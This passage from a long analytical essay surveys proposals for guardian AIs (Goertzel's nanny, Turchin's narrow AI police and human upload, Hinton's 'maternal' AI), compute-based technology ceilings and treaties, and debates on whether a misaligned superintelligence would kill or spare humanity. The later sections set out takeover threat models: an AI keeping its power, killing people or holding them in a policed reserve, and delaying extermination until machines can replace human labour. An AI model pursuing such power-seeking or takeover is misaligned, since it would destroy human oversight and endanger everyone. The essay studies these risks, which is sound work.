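Goertzel wasn't consistent about when the nanny would give up power. Its goal was to do so "within 200 years", which would allow it to leave early. But when a critic objected that people might learn to build a safe superintelligence after 20 years and then have to wait another 180, he agreed that they would, and said they would be having a good time anyway. The wait does little harm if the nanny is reliable. But if it had a 0.1% chance of going badly wrong each year, the chance of disaster during those 180 years would be about 16%.

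Goertzel suggested that if nobody knew how to launch a good Singularity after 200 years, people could launch the nanny again for another couple of hundred years, perhaps with a more sophisticated condition for giving up control. This makes the date more like a review than an end. Asked what would happen after that first 200 years, he said that he had no idea and that this was the point, because people would know far more by then.

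### Is a safe nanny easier to build than a Friendly AI?

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon raised the main objection to the nanny in their paper *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. As LessWrong summarises it, programming a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a Friendly AI. If they are right, the proposal is wrong to assume that a safe nanny would be much easier to build than the superintelligence it was supposed to wait for.

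In *Fai-Complete*, Alex_Altair, Costanza R and Sotala call a problem "Friendly AI-complete" if solving it is equivalent to creating Friendly AI, and they list the nanny as a proposed design to which this might apply. LessWrong notes that the label doesn't mean an unrestricted Friendly AI would be easier to build. Commenting on Althaus's post, Vladimir Nesov suggested that a nanny seems even harder to build than a Friendly AI, because its builders must make it safe and also make it carry out one specific wish.

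Goertzel had already replied to a critic who thought a nanny AI would be harder to build than a Friendly AI. He argued that a Friendly AI would have to keep its goals while repeatedly rewriting itself into something far more intelligent, and nobody knew how to ensure that. The nanny would barely rewrite itself, so he considered it "merely" a very difficult engineering project. Like Yudkowsky, he thought that power corrupts only humans. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that almost any AI would seek resources and power. Goertzel replied that this applied to AIs competing with rivals of similar strength, and that the nanny would have no such rivals unless somebody got past its defences.

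His first reply is partly right, because a cap on self-improvement avoids one hard problem. But the builders would still have to choose the right goals and get the machine to adopt them. So jimrandomh liked the cap as a short stage in developing and testing an AI, but thought a capped AI with full control of the world was nearly as hard to make safe as an uncapped one.

The reply to Omohundro is less convincing, because power is useful even to an AI without competitors. The nanny would have a reason to keep its power, since losing power early would prevent it from achieving its other goals.

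Goertzel expected advanced AI to have explicit goals that programmers could write in. He admitted that turning an AI into a nanny might be much harder if it instead closely copied the brain and its designers only weakly understood how it worked. Today's leading systems don't copy the brain closely, but they are neural networks that engineers train rather than program and only partly understand, so his caveat now applies to the most likely way of building a nanny.

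### Making the guardian weaker

Alexey Turchin, a researcher on global risks, thought that an AI as far above humans as humans are above apes would already be a superintelligence, with the usual problems of control. In *Narrow AI Nanny*, he assumes that nobody can make a self-improving superintelligence safe, but also that only powerful AI could stop others from building one. He therefore proposes that humans use *narrow AI* as a tool. Such AI outperforms people at particular tasks, such as breaking codes or recognising faces, but lacks general intelligence.

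The plan has four steps:

1. A state uses narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over all others, and knows that it has one.
2. It takes over the world.
3. It sets up a worldwide "AI police" to watch for unauthorised AI research, biological threats and nuclear weapons.
4. It bans advanced AI or develops it slowly in some safe way.

Turchin thought the most likely candidates were the Chinese government and the US National Security Agency. He expected any advantage to be temporary, perhaps a year at most, so a state would have to act quickly, though it might not know it was ahead. The British codebreakers of the Second World War could tell they were ahead, because Germany would have switched to harder codes if it had had similar machines. A state that could read everyone's secrets would likewise know how strong its opponents were, and could later use much the same system for policing.

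The AI police would have monitoring equipment in every research centre capable of building dangerous AI, and would look for early signs of trouble. Turchin gives the example of New Orleans, where Palantir's software analysed people's social networks to identify potential criminals, whom the police then watched more closely.

The great advantage of a narrow guardian is that it has no ambitions of its own. But people would run it, and they could be corrupted, which is a risk Goertzel's AI nanny was meant to avoid. Turchin warned that a state using one might misjudge its strength and start a world war, or win and become a corrupt totalitarian government. The AI police might watch everyone except the people in charge of them. The state might also miss new dangers unless it used more advanced AI, which would bring back the problem of controlling AI.

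Turchin didn't recommend the plan, which he described as what a "rational" agent might do. He would have preferred countries to set up a committee through the United Nations to prevent global risks, though he thought it would need AI police too. The plan assumed that narrow AI was advancing while general AI lagged behind. General-purpose models have since become the leading systems, so a state seeking an advantage would have little reason to rely on narrow tools.

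Turchin also considered making a human the guardian. *First human upload as AI Nanny* proposes uploading someone with years of training in moral philosophy, programming and AI safety, who doesn't mind being copied or restarted. An upload would already have human values and common sense, and other people could understand its reasoning. It would struggle to make itself more intelligent, because a brain is too large and messy a program for it to redesign. Turchin estimates that running the upload 1,000 times faster would improve its performance only by roughly the logarithm of 1,000, which is about 3 or 7 depending on the base.

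But an upload would also have human faults. Turchin's list includes a tendency to abuse power, changing moods, mental illness and thoughts of revolt. Most humans would also prefer not to be switched off when their task is finished, which is a serious defect in a temporary guardian. The upload might feel like a slave, and Turchin acknowledges that it could be wrong to put someone in that position.

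He thought that testing and a supporting framework of narrow AI could correct many of these faults. But when he wrote, scientists couldn't yet simulate even the nervous system of a tiny worm whose connections they had mapped. He suggested imitating the functions of the brain's parts instead, and adjusting the result until it behaved like a particular person. A simple and effective imitation would be dangerous, because it would be the kind of general AI that the guardian is supposed to prevent.

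Turchin describes both guardians as temporary, but neither has an end date. The AI police might become unnecessary if slow research led to a safe superintelligence, though the people running the police would decide when that had happened.

### An AI that cares

Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, hopes that a superintelligence might protect people because it cares about them. In August 2025, he called for AIs with "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*). "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies," he said (Fortune, 2025). He said a mother with her baby was the only example he knew of a more intelligent being under the sway of a less intelligent one.

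Hinton's proposal is more a hope about what an AI might want than a design, since he gives no list of goals and no date for a handover. He says that people need AI mothers rather than AI assistants, because "you can't fire your mother". TechCentral.ie, which quotes the line, calls the metaphor sexist for assuming that care is feminine, though it accepts that he may not have meant it that way. That is a fair complaint about the wording, but not an objection to the proposal itself. A more serious problem is that relatives, neighbours and courts can step in when a human mother neglects her child, but nobody could step in if a superintelligence neglected people.

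Uzwyshyn objects that mothers learn to care within a relationship. A mother notices how today's cry differs from yesterday's and what has comforted this child before, and Uzwyshyn thinks programmers can't reduce such knowledge to rules. This may be less of an obstacle than it seems, because modern AI learns most of what it does from examples. But even an AI that understood a baby's cry perfectly might not care about the baby.

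Hinton has continued to promote the idea, including at TU Wien Informatics' *#LiveStream* (2026), a public lecture in Vienna on 23 October. But three days earlier in Tenerife, he questioned whether a protective drive could last in systems that can change their own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026).

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) tested a small version of this problem, with the AI as the child. In a simulated world, a few people sometimes became thirsty and asked for water, which might be poisoned. A "child" network could bring the water, replace it with clean water, or earn a reward by doing its own task. A "mother" network stopped harmful actions and taught the child to judge which actions were acceptable. The mother then left, while the child kept learning and its own task became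 more rewarding.

The lesson lasted only because a veto removed any action that the child's learned judgment rated too harmful, however large the reward, as long as a better action was available. With the protections in place, the networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 trials. Balogh also analysed a softer arrangement that only reduced the value of harmful actions, and found that a large enough reward could outweigh the reduction. Hinton hopes that a caring AI could switch off its care but wouldn't want to. That remains untested, because Balogh has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep the veto. The experiment also used a tiny world and did not show that the child was more capable than its mother.

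Constantin (2026) reports in *'We're creating alien beings'* that Hinton, who proposes giving AI maternal instincts, also joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. A body like this might be necessary even if his proposal worked, because a caring AI could protect people only if nobody built a stronger one that didn't care.

A good mother also helps her children learn to manage without her, and *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) argues that good caregivers support the growing independence of the people they look after. If an AI instead gave people what they asked for and removed every difficulty, they could lose the ability to work out what matters to them, make commitments despite uncertainty, and hold one another to their promises, because these skills need practice.

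Goertzel's nanny is supposed to give humanity time to mature, but it would also run much of the world and remove many of the problems that people now have to solve together. If Rousse is right, people might be less able to judge a successor after 200 years than they were when they switched the nanny on.

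## How low would a technology ceiling have to be, and who could enforce it?

Tegmark's *gatekeeper*, which forbids only the creation of another superintelligence, would do far less than Goertzel's nanny. It wouldn't abolish disease or manage the economy. In Conn's summary, a world with a gatekeeper has plenty of cyborgs and helper robots with slightly less than human intelligence.

Conn doesn't explain how this one prohibition could leave technological progress "forever stymied". One reason is probably that superintelligence would be the greatest source of new technology. People would have to do without its discoveries, and a gatekeeper that interfered as little as possible might not share its own. The prohibition would also cover earlier steps toward superintelligence. A robot as capable as a good AI engineer could help design a better robot, which may be why the helpers stay below human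 level. An implant that made its owner a far better programmer would raise the same problem. But "forever stymied" seems too strong if it means that nothing would improve, because better bridges and vaccines don't bring anyone much closer to superintelligence.

### What a rival AI needs

How far a ceiling reaches into ordinary life depends on which ingredients of a rival AI the enforcer restricts:

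- Chips: Turchin and colleagues put the number of chip factories at around 200 in 2019. Closing them all would end the supply of new computers, and phones, cars and hospital scanners would wear out with no replacements. A limit on specialised AI chips alone would affect few people directly.
- Energy: an authority could ration electricity to large data centres, which would make AI services scarce and expensive. Cutting off everyone would also stop refrigerators and water pumps.
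- Algorithms: these are the methods by which an AI learns and works. Restricting them means forbidding some research and censoring some publications, perhaps including parts of mathematics and neuroscience.
- Skilled people: probably only thousands or tens of thousands could contribute to such research, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They would lose the freedom to work in their own field, and inspectors might interview them regularly.
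- Capable AI assistants: an AI that can do AI research can replace the skilled people. Limiting such assistants would also deprive engineers and scientists of them, because an assistant that writes excellent software can write AI software too.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that limits on human researchers would achieve far less once AI systems could automate their work. There are already signs of this. In *AI software progress*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, looks at contributors to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The share of working days on which they completed very demanding pieces of code rose from about 2% to about 8% in the year to mid-2026. Epoch takes this as a sign of AI's help.

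### Why the ceiling would have to keep falling

Most proposals start with chips, because chips are easier to count than ideas. The usual measure of the computing power that goes into an AI is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Suppose that training a dangerous AI would take 10²⁷ of them today, and that governments set a limit 1,000 times lower, at 10²⁴. Suppose also that better algorithms divide the requirement by three each year, a rate chosen only for illustration. The number of years before the requirement falls to the limit is

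log 1,000 ÷ log 3 ≈ 6.3.

After that, a developer could train the dangerous AI without exceeding the limit. To keep the thousandfold margin, governments would have to lower the limit threefold every year. After ten years it would be about 59,000 times lower, at 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. An H100, a chip widely used for AI, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. One H100 would need about 32 years to reach the original limit but less than five hours to reach the new one, so the rule would have to cover individual chips as well as giant data centres.

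Barnett expects that controlling AI by limiting computing power would probably become infeasible if algorithms kept improving, for example once a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try. They conclude that governments would have to restrict research as well as hardware.

Cheaper hardware weakens a ceiling that works because few people can afford the chips, but it doesn't affect a limit on operations. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power each year. Together with threefold annual algorithmic progress, this would cut the price of training the dangerous AI by a factor of 4.5 a year, or 1,000 in about 4.6 years.

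Nobody knows the rate of algorithmic progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an analysis of 231 language models, in which the computing power needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 2.7-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. This estimate includes gains from better training data as well as better algorithms.

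MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives higher figures. It estimates that the compute needed to match older models fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, depending on how the results are combined, and it expects a fall of about 20-fold over the following year. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a gain of only 1.6-fold a year when the amount of data and the size of the model stay fixed.

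| Estimate | Yearly fall in computing power needed | Time until a limit 1,000 times below the danger point fails |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 1.6-fold | 14.7 years |
| Illustrative rate | 3-fold | 6.3 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 3.0 years |
| MIRI, expected rate | 20-fold | 2.3 years |
| MIRI, higher figure for 2023–2025 | 60-fold | 1.7 years |

However, most of these estimates come from a period when developers were also using far more computing power each year. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts that growth at about fivefold a year for the largest models. A ceiling would stop this growth, which might also slow algorithmic progress.

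Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested how much progress depends on scale. Earlier work had found that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The team removed individual innovations from small models and measured how much more computing power the models then needed. With estimates from other studies added, they could account for less than a hundredfold improvement at small scales. Most of the rest came from changes that help more as training runs grow, mainly the switch to the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. A hundredfold improvement over 11 years is about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, the limit in the example would last more than 16 years.

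A government couldn't rely on this. The experiments used tiny models, and Epoch AI points out that the results for large models depend on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. Researchers might also change what they work on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a model in which AI stops improving once computing power stops growing, but notes that a long-term limit might lead people to develop algorithms that make better use of small training runs.

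### A frontier ban, a freeze or a return to farming

The mildest ceiling would ban only *frontier AI*, here meaning AI more capable than the best existing systems. People could keep those systems and go on inventing almost everything else. Scher and colleagues would also allow new AI for particular uses, such as self-driving cars.

Such a ban has to come before anyone trains a dangerous model. Barnett explains that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but that a few chips can run it once it is trained. The model's owner also couldn't prove to other countries that it had deleted every copy. A later ban would have to control even small groups of chips, so it would no longer be mild.

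A freeze at today's technology might offer little more protection than a looser ceiling. It would stop new medicines and better batteries, which have little to do with rival AIs, while leaving the world's data centres in place. If a new algorithm could allow a superintelligence to run in those data centres, the freeze would have to cover ideas as well as machines.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) calls a general halt to technology "exceedingly unpromising". It would require people almost everywhere to stop inventing things, and he thinks a successful halt would itself be an existential catastrophe because humanity would stagnate permanently.

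A return to pre-industrial life would remove chips and electricity, so it would leave the widest safety margin, but it would also be by far the most destructive ceiling. About a billion people were alive in 1800, compared with more than eight billion now, and modern farming depends on fuel, machinery and artificial fertiliser. Unless the population first fell over generations, most people would probably starve. The Amish, the model for Tegmark's reversion scenario, accept their limits voluntarily and can trade with the industrial society around them.

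Even the lowest technology ceiling needs someone to enforce it. Turchin and colleagues consider a ceiling imposed suddenly by nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which destroy unprotected electronics. They expect that this could cause mass starvation and still fail, since the survivors could rebuild industry and then AI.

### Could people enforce a ceiling themselves?

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were threatening to make humans an endangered species. He wanted scientists to restrain themselves through *relinquishment*, which meant limiting dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge" (quoted by IATP, an agricultural policy institute). He cited the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons, and thought that verification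 would require scientists to adopt strict codes of ethics.

The 1972 treaty against biological weapons is a less encouraging precedent than it looks. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. Biological weapons also had little commercial value, so companies had little reason to resist the ban. AI is worth a great deal to the companies and countries that would have to give it up.

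Ray Kurzweil thought that these technologies were inevitable. His *Promise and Peril* (2000) argued for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead of Joy's broader relinquishment. Under Kurzweil's narrower version, a government might forbid machines that copy themselves in the wild but permit the rest of nanotechnology. AI is harder to divide this way, because the same chips and many of the same methods can produce a medical assistant or a rival superintelligence.

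Bostrom explains why voluntary restraint may not be enough. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are useful or harmless, but a black ball is a technology that would by default destroy civilisation. His *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that continued technological progress will eventually make such devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible acts, no global authority can reliably stop states, and people have a wide variety of motives.

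If anybody could make a nuclear bomb at home, one murderous person in a million would be too many. Extremely effective preventive policing might deal with that danger, but people with ordinary motives can also cause disaster. Bostrom imagines that Manhattan Project scientists had found a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to settle the question. They might have gone ahead anyway, fearing that Germany would get the bomb first. Police can't solve this problem if their own government is taking the risk, so Bostrom also considers global governance.

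Bostrom does support limits on particularly dangerous research. He also wants protective inventions to arrive before the threats they guard against, but he notes that this alone can't remove a lasting threat. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable and stresses the dangers of relying too much on governance. Those dangers matter even if Bostrom is right about technology, because an authority that could stop every dangerous inventor could also stop its political opponents.

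Turchin and colleagues thought that an agency able to enforce a worldwide ban on AI would amount to a world government designed to contain AI. They saw little chance of countries creating one unless a spectacular accident frightened them into it.

Newer proposals try to make enforcement easier by relying on the fact that only a few companies can make advanced AI chips. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes closing the "gates" to AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. People could still build what he calls Tool AI, which lacks at least one of these properties or stays under firm human control. He proposes a starting limit of 10²⁷ FLOP on the total computation behind any AI output, and a speed limit of 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the speed of 100,000 H100s. Chips could require a licence that a regulator had to keep renewing, so the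 regulator could switch the AI off by withholding renewal. Developers of the most dangerous systems would also be legally responsible for any harm, even if they had been careful.

Aguirre admits that cheaper hardware and better algorithms would make these limits harder to maintain, and he presents the plan partly as a way to gain time. His computing limits might stop a runaway superintelligence but still allow AI powerful enough to cause serious harm, so he also proposes liability and safety rules.

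MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit a thousand times lower than Aguirre's, and would require approval and monitoring above 10²² FLOP. Several models already exceed the 10²⁴ limit, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about four times that much computation to train. These models could stay in use, but nobody could train new ones on that scale.

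Under the treaty, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Governments would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification. The United States and China would lead the coalition. It would respond to violations first with diplomacy and sanctions, and could go as far as directly disrupting a project.

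Scher and colleagues acknowledge that tracking researchers and centralising AI hardware could help an authoritarian government. They reply that the present course is worse, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. The comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is close and somebody can control it. Someone who thinks it is decades away would have less reason to accept the surveillance now.

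Even a treaty that both sides wanted might not last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival powers whose computing power keeps doubling every six months. The longer the pause lasted, the more hardware a country would have, and the faster it could advance if it secretly resumed development. In Gan's example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months two years later. Its rival would have less time to respond, so deterring it would take more monitoring.

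After 18.9 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the price of monitoring delays that point to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. These figures are illustrative and depend on assumed costs and benefits, but they show why a lasting ban might need to stop the world from accumulating chips. Scher and colleagues considered shutting down existing chips and the supply chain, after which a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose a more permissive plan so that people could keep using safe AI.

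At the end of 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union has banned superintelligence, and there is no international ban. Aguirre notes that the European Union's 2024 AI Act doesn't treat superintelligence as an unacceptable risk or prevent companies from developing it. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills in the United States and the United Kingdom that would go further.

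On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent American ban on artificial superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. A new federal agency would enforce the ban, and advanced AI development would pause until the agency was running and had made its rules. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking similar bans abroad.

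Its definition of superintelligence includes any AI that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This threshold is much lower than the usual one, and would put the legal limit close to the one in Tegmark's gatekeeper world, where robots are slightly less intelligent than people.

### What if a superintelligence enforced it?

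A superintelligence strong enough to impose a ceiling alone wouldn't need an agreement between rival governments, so it would avoid the problem that Gan describes. It could also exempt itself from the ceiling and keep improving, whereas inspectors enforcing a human ban have much the same technology as the people they inspect. A misaligned AI would still have to use some of its resources, however few, to police people.

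A superintelligence would also have a better idea of where the danger begins than human authorities, who have to guess. Even experts can guess badly. Bostrom gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. Scientists predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium, and the actual yield was 15 megatons. A superintelligence that had already designed its own successors would know much more about what a rival needs. If it had found nearly the most efficient algorithms possible, it could set a hardware limit below what those algorithms require, and human researchers would never overtake it.

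A technology limit that was safe for ever might have to be extremely low. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, less than many laptops use, so general intelligence doesn't inherently need a data centre. If a superintelligence knew how to build a dangerous AI on a home computer, its hardware limit would have to rule out home computers, unless it checked every program people ran on them, as a Sysop would. People would then have better technology but less privacy.

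The height of the ceiling would also depend on how much risk the enforcer accepted. Tegmark's gatekeeper interferes only as much as "necessary", which doesn't specify an acceptable level of risk. If it had to make the chance of a rival as small as possible, it might ban a branch of mathematics because of a one-in-a-billion chance that the research would lead to a better learning algorithm. If it could tolerate a small fixed risk, or was confident it could stop a rival late in its construction, it could leave mathematicians alone.

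## Would a misaligned AI keep humans in a reserve, and in what form?

A misaligned superintelligence could avoid having to enforce a technology ceiling by killing everyone who might break it. A long argument about whether it would do so began with Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), published on LessWrong.

Soares was writing about an AI that is completely indifferent to people. It would have a use for the energy in living things, and if it also enclosed the Sun in a *Dyson sphere*, a shell of collectors that captures all the light, Earth would freeze. People might also build a rival AI. Soares thinks it would be easier to take people apart than to secure everything the AI owned against whatever they built next, because monitoring would have to work even while people tried to subvert it.

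Soares compares people to horses. The horse population fell sharply after the car was invented, and many of the remaining horses are alive because somebody likes them. People would be safe with an AI that liked having them around, but Soares thinks that making an AI care about them even a little is almost as hard as making it share human aims completely.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, replied in the comments. He thought an AI takeover might well kill billions of people, but put the chance nearer 50% than 99%. In his view, Soares had left out the numbers. Killing everyone might gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Sparing people would mainly slow the AI down, because industry growing as fast as possible would wreck their habitat. Christiano guessed that the delay would be about a month. He added that even a moderately advanced civilisation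 could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to far below one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

If sparing people takes so few resources, slight preferences decide whether an AI does it. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano pointed out that most societies would spend far more than that on many goals, including preserving the environment and not killing people they mostly don't care about. He couldn't see how anyone could be confident that an AI would care less than that about its creators.

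Carl Shulman, who agreed with almost all of Christiano's comment, answered the point about monitoring. He argued that several superintelligent "AI police per human" would take few resources compared with the energy needed to keep the humans alive. The police could also run the reserve's machinery, and they would be copies of AIs and robots that the AI already used everywhere else. Soares had given low odds to humanity being "confined to the solar system, and shackled forever to a low tech level". Shulman said he was thinking more of humanity getting a small share of resources, and that the AI could avoid both limits using few resources.

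A rough calculation supports him. A human body uses about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts. If each person also had ten guards using 1,000 watts each (an illustrative figure), people and guards together would use about a fifth of a trillionth of the Sun's output.

Soares replied that his post explained only why an indifferent AI would kill people. He wasn't highly confident that humanity wouldn't get "a small future on a spare asteroid-turned-computer". He hadn't thought much about that possibility because he cared far more about who would control the rest of the universe. Shulman objected that most people care more about whether they and their families will die.

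### The price of sparing people

The dispute can be written as one inequality. An AI that weighs costs against benefits would spare and police humans if

V > K + q × L

Here V is the value the AI places on human survival, K is the amount of resources needed to keep and police people, q is the chance that those people build a successful rival, and L is the loss that rival would cause the AI. V, K and L are measured as fractions of everything the AI could ever own, so L is 1 if the rival would take it all.

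Suppose K is one billionth and a rival would take everything. If q is one in a billion, the AI spares people only if it values their survival at more than two billionths. If q is one in a million, that threshold rises to about one millionth, or 500 times as much, although keeping people takes no more resources.

A technology ceiling works by lowering q, the chance of a rival. An AI that values human survival at ten billionths of what it would lose to a rival would kill people if that chance were one in a million, but would let them live if a ban on large computers cut it to one in a billion.

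Good policing also lowers q, so Shulman thinks the AI could do without a low technology ceiling. But an AI that cared only whether people survived would pick whichever method used fewer resources, even if the difference was tiny. Shulman's argument shows that a reserve could have advanced technology, but to get it, people would need an AI that also cared a little about how they lived.

A rival would probably have the best chance of succeeding just after the takeover. In another comment, Shulman argues that once an aligned AI has built up industry in space, no later AI could close the gap in resources, even if it caught up technologically. The same should hold if the AI in charge is misaligned. The exception would be a weapon that let a small group destroy a much larger civilisation, but Shulman expects the larger civilisation to discover it first and ban it. Unfortunately, an AI might decide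 early on whether to kill people, when it still had some reason to fear them.

Early on, a misaligned AI might also need humans. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that people run the power plants AI depends on, and that the chips it runs on last only about five to seven years. Making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, and much of the knowledge exists only in engineers' heads. An AI that killed everyone before testing whether it could do all this work itself would risk its own survival, and people might notice the tests. This is a reason to delay killing people, but only until machines can do the work.

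### Would a rich AI spare $77?

Yudkowsky argued on Twitter in 2024 that an AI with the resources of the whole Solar System wouldn't necessarily spare Earth, as some people hope, just because it would hardly need it. Earth intercepts about 0.45 billionths of the Sun's light, so an AI that left a hole in its Dyson sphere to let Earth have its sunlight would give up that fraction of the Sun's energy. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire, is about $77. Arnault could easily send you $77, but being rich doesn't mean he will.

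People also couldn't count on buying their sunlight. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania. When each country does more of what it is relatively good at and they trade, Freedonia needs 25 hours of work instead of 26 for the same food, and Sylvania needs 45 instead of 50. But Ricardo's law only compares trading with not trading, so it doesn't show that Freedonia gains more from trade than from taking Sylvania's land. To pay for their sunlight, people would have to use it to make something the AI valued more than what the AI could make with the same light.

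An AI with modest ambitions might not want all the sunlight, but Yudkowsky expects companies to keep building ambitious AIs because an AI that works tenaciously on hard problems earns more money. If an AI escaped into the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, its makers would consider it a failure and build another.

Yudkowsky later stressed that his point was narrow. Arnault would spend $77 on something he wanted, so what matters is whether an AI wants people to live, not how rich it is. In terms of the inequality, Yudkowsky argues that if V is zero, making K smaller never helps. Christiano could accept this, since he argues that V probably isn't zero.

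One commenter on the Arnault comparison estimated that he had given about $100 million to charity, roughly 0.1% of his fortune. The writer Gwern replied that Arnault picks his own causes, such as rebuilding Notre-Dame, and that nothing makes humanity an especially likely cause for an AI. He imagined a future model, GPT-100, telling people that if it gave them an Earth, all the GPT-99s would want one too. Nesov answered that humans already exist, so an AI can't avoid choosing what happens to them. This distinguishes people from the countless beings an AI might create, but not from the GPT-99s, which would also already exist.

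Turchin asked instead whether Arnault would kill his mother for $77 if he expected other billionaires to find out. An AI might one day meet alien superintelligences, which might not trust it if it had killed its creators to save so little. Another commenter objected that humans could no more bargain with a superintelligence than rocks can, so killing them would reveal little about how the AI treats its equals. The aliens might still be wary, since they couldn't be sure the AI would always regard them as equals.

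### Caring about people in the wrong way

The inequality treats the AI's concern for people as a single number, which leaves out what exactly the AI cares about. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that an AI picks up a preference for "free people getting what they want" and spends a billionth of the universe on it. They think even this would probably end badly, because most of the many ways to interpret those words are not what people would want.

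The AI might grant every wish, including somebody's wish for humanity's destruction. It might satisfy spite and vengeance as readily as love, or hold people forever to the values of the 2020s. It might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes because they are the most numerous animals.

An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might also edit humans to suit its other preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people who love nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, if they could. Such an AI could value an edited population highly and the existing one hardly at all.

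Their examples show how a reserve could go wrong, but not how often it would. An AI that learned its ideas from human writing might interpret freedom much as people do, at least at first. A commenter under Soares's post suggested that AIs trained on human culture might come to respect the boundaries of any being whose welfare matters morally. Such an AI would feel no special affection for humans and wouldn't create them if they didn't exist, but it would leave existing humans alone. People might be freer in its reserve than in one run by an AI that felt more affection for them but had plans for improvement.

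### How many people would survive?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guesses in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that if misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, about 50% of people die in expectation, and the chance of human extinction is about 25%. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

Greenblatt considers three causes of death. The largest is industrial expansion, which could boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for materials. He thinks there is an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough. The chance that a small motive exists and suffices is therefore

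0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68,

or roughly 70%. He also sees perhaps a 30% chance of a large motive, one worth more than a thousandth of the AIs' concern, which improves the odds slightly. Overall he puts the chance that industry kills a large fraction of humanity at about 25%, which includes a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

An AI's slight concern for people might not save them if the AI is impatient. If a month's delay would lose it more than a millionth of what it wants, a concern worth a billionth won't make it wait. Competition between AIs could also make sparing people too great a sacrifice. Or the AI might never get round to it. Greenblatt notes that human organisations are very bad at pursuing tiny, cheap priorities unrelated to the rest of their work.

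The takeover itself could also kill people. Weaker AIs might find it easier to take over by causing a pandemic, or to keep power with fewer people left to resist. If industry doesn't cause extinction, Greenblatt guesses that the takeover kills 25% of people in expectation, with a 5% chance of extinction. Some AIs might also want people dead or changed beyond recognition. He gives this an 8% chance of killing many people, including a 4% chance of killing everyone.

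Together these causes give a chance of extinction of about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die, so the expected share of deaths is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

In an earlier comment under Soares's post, he gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people. He later lowered this to about 20%.

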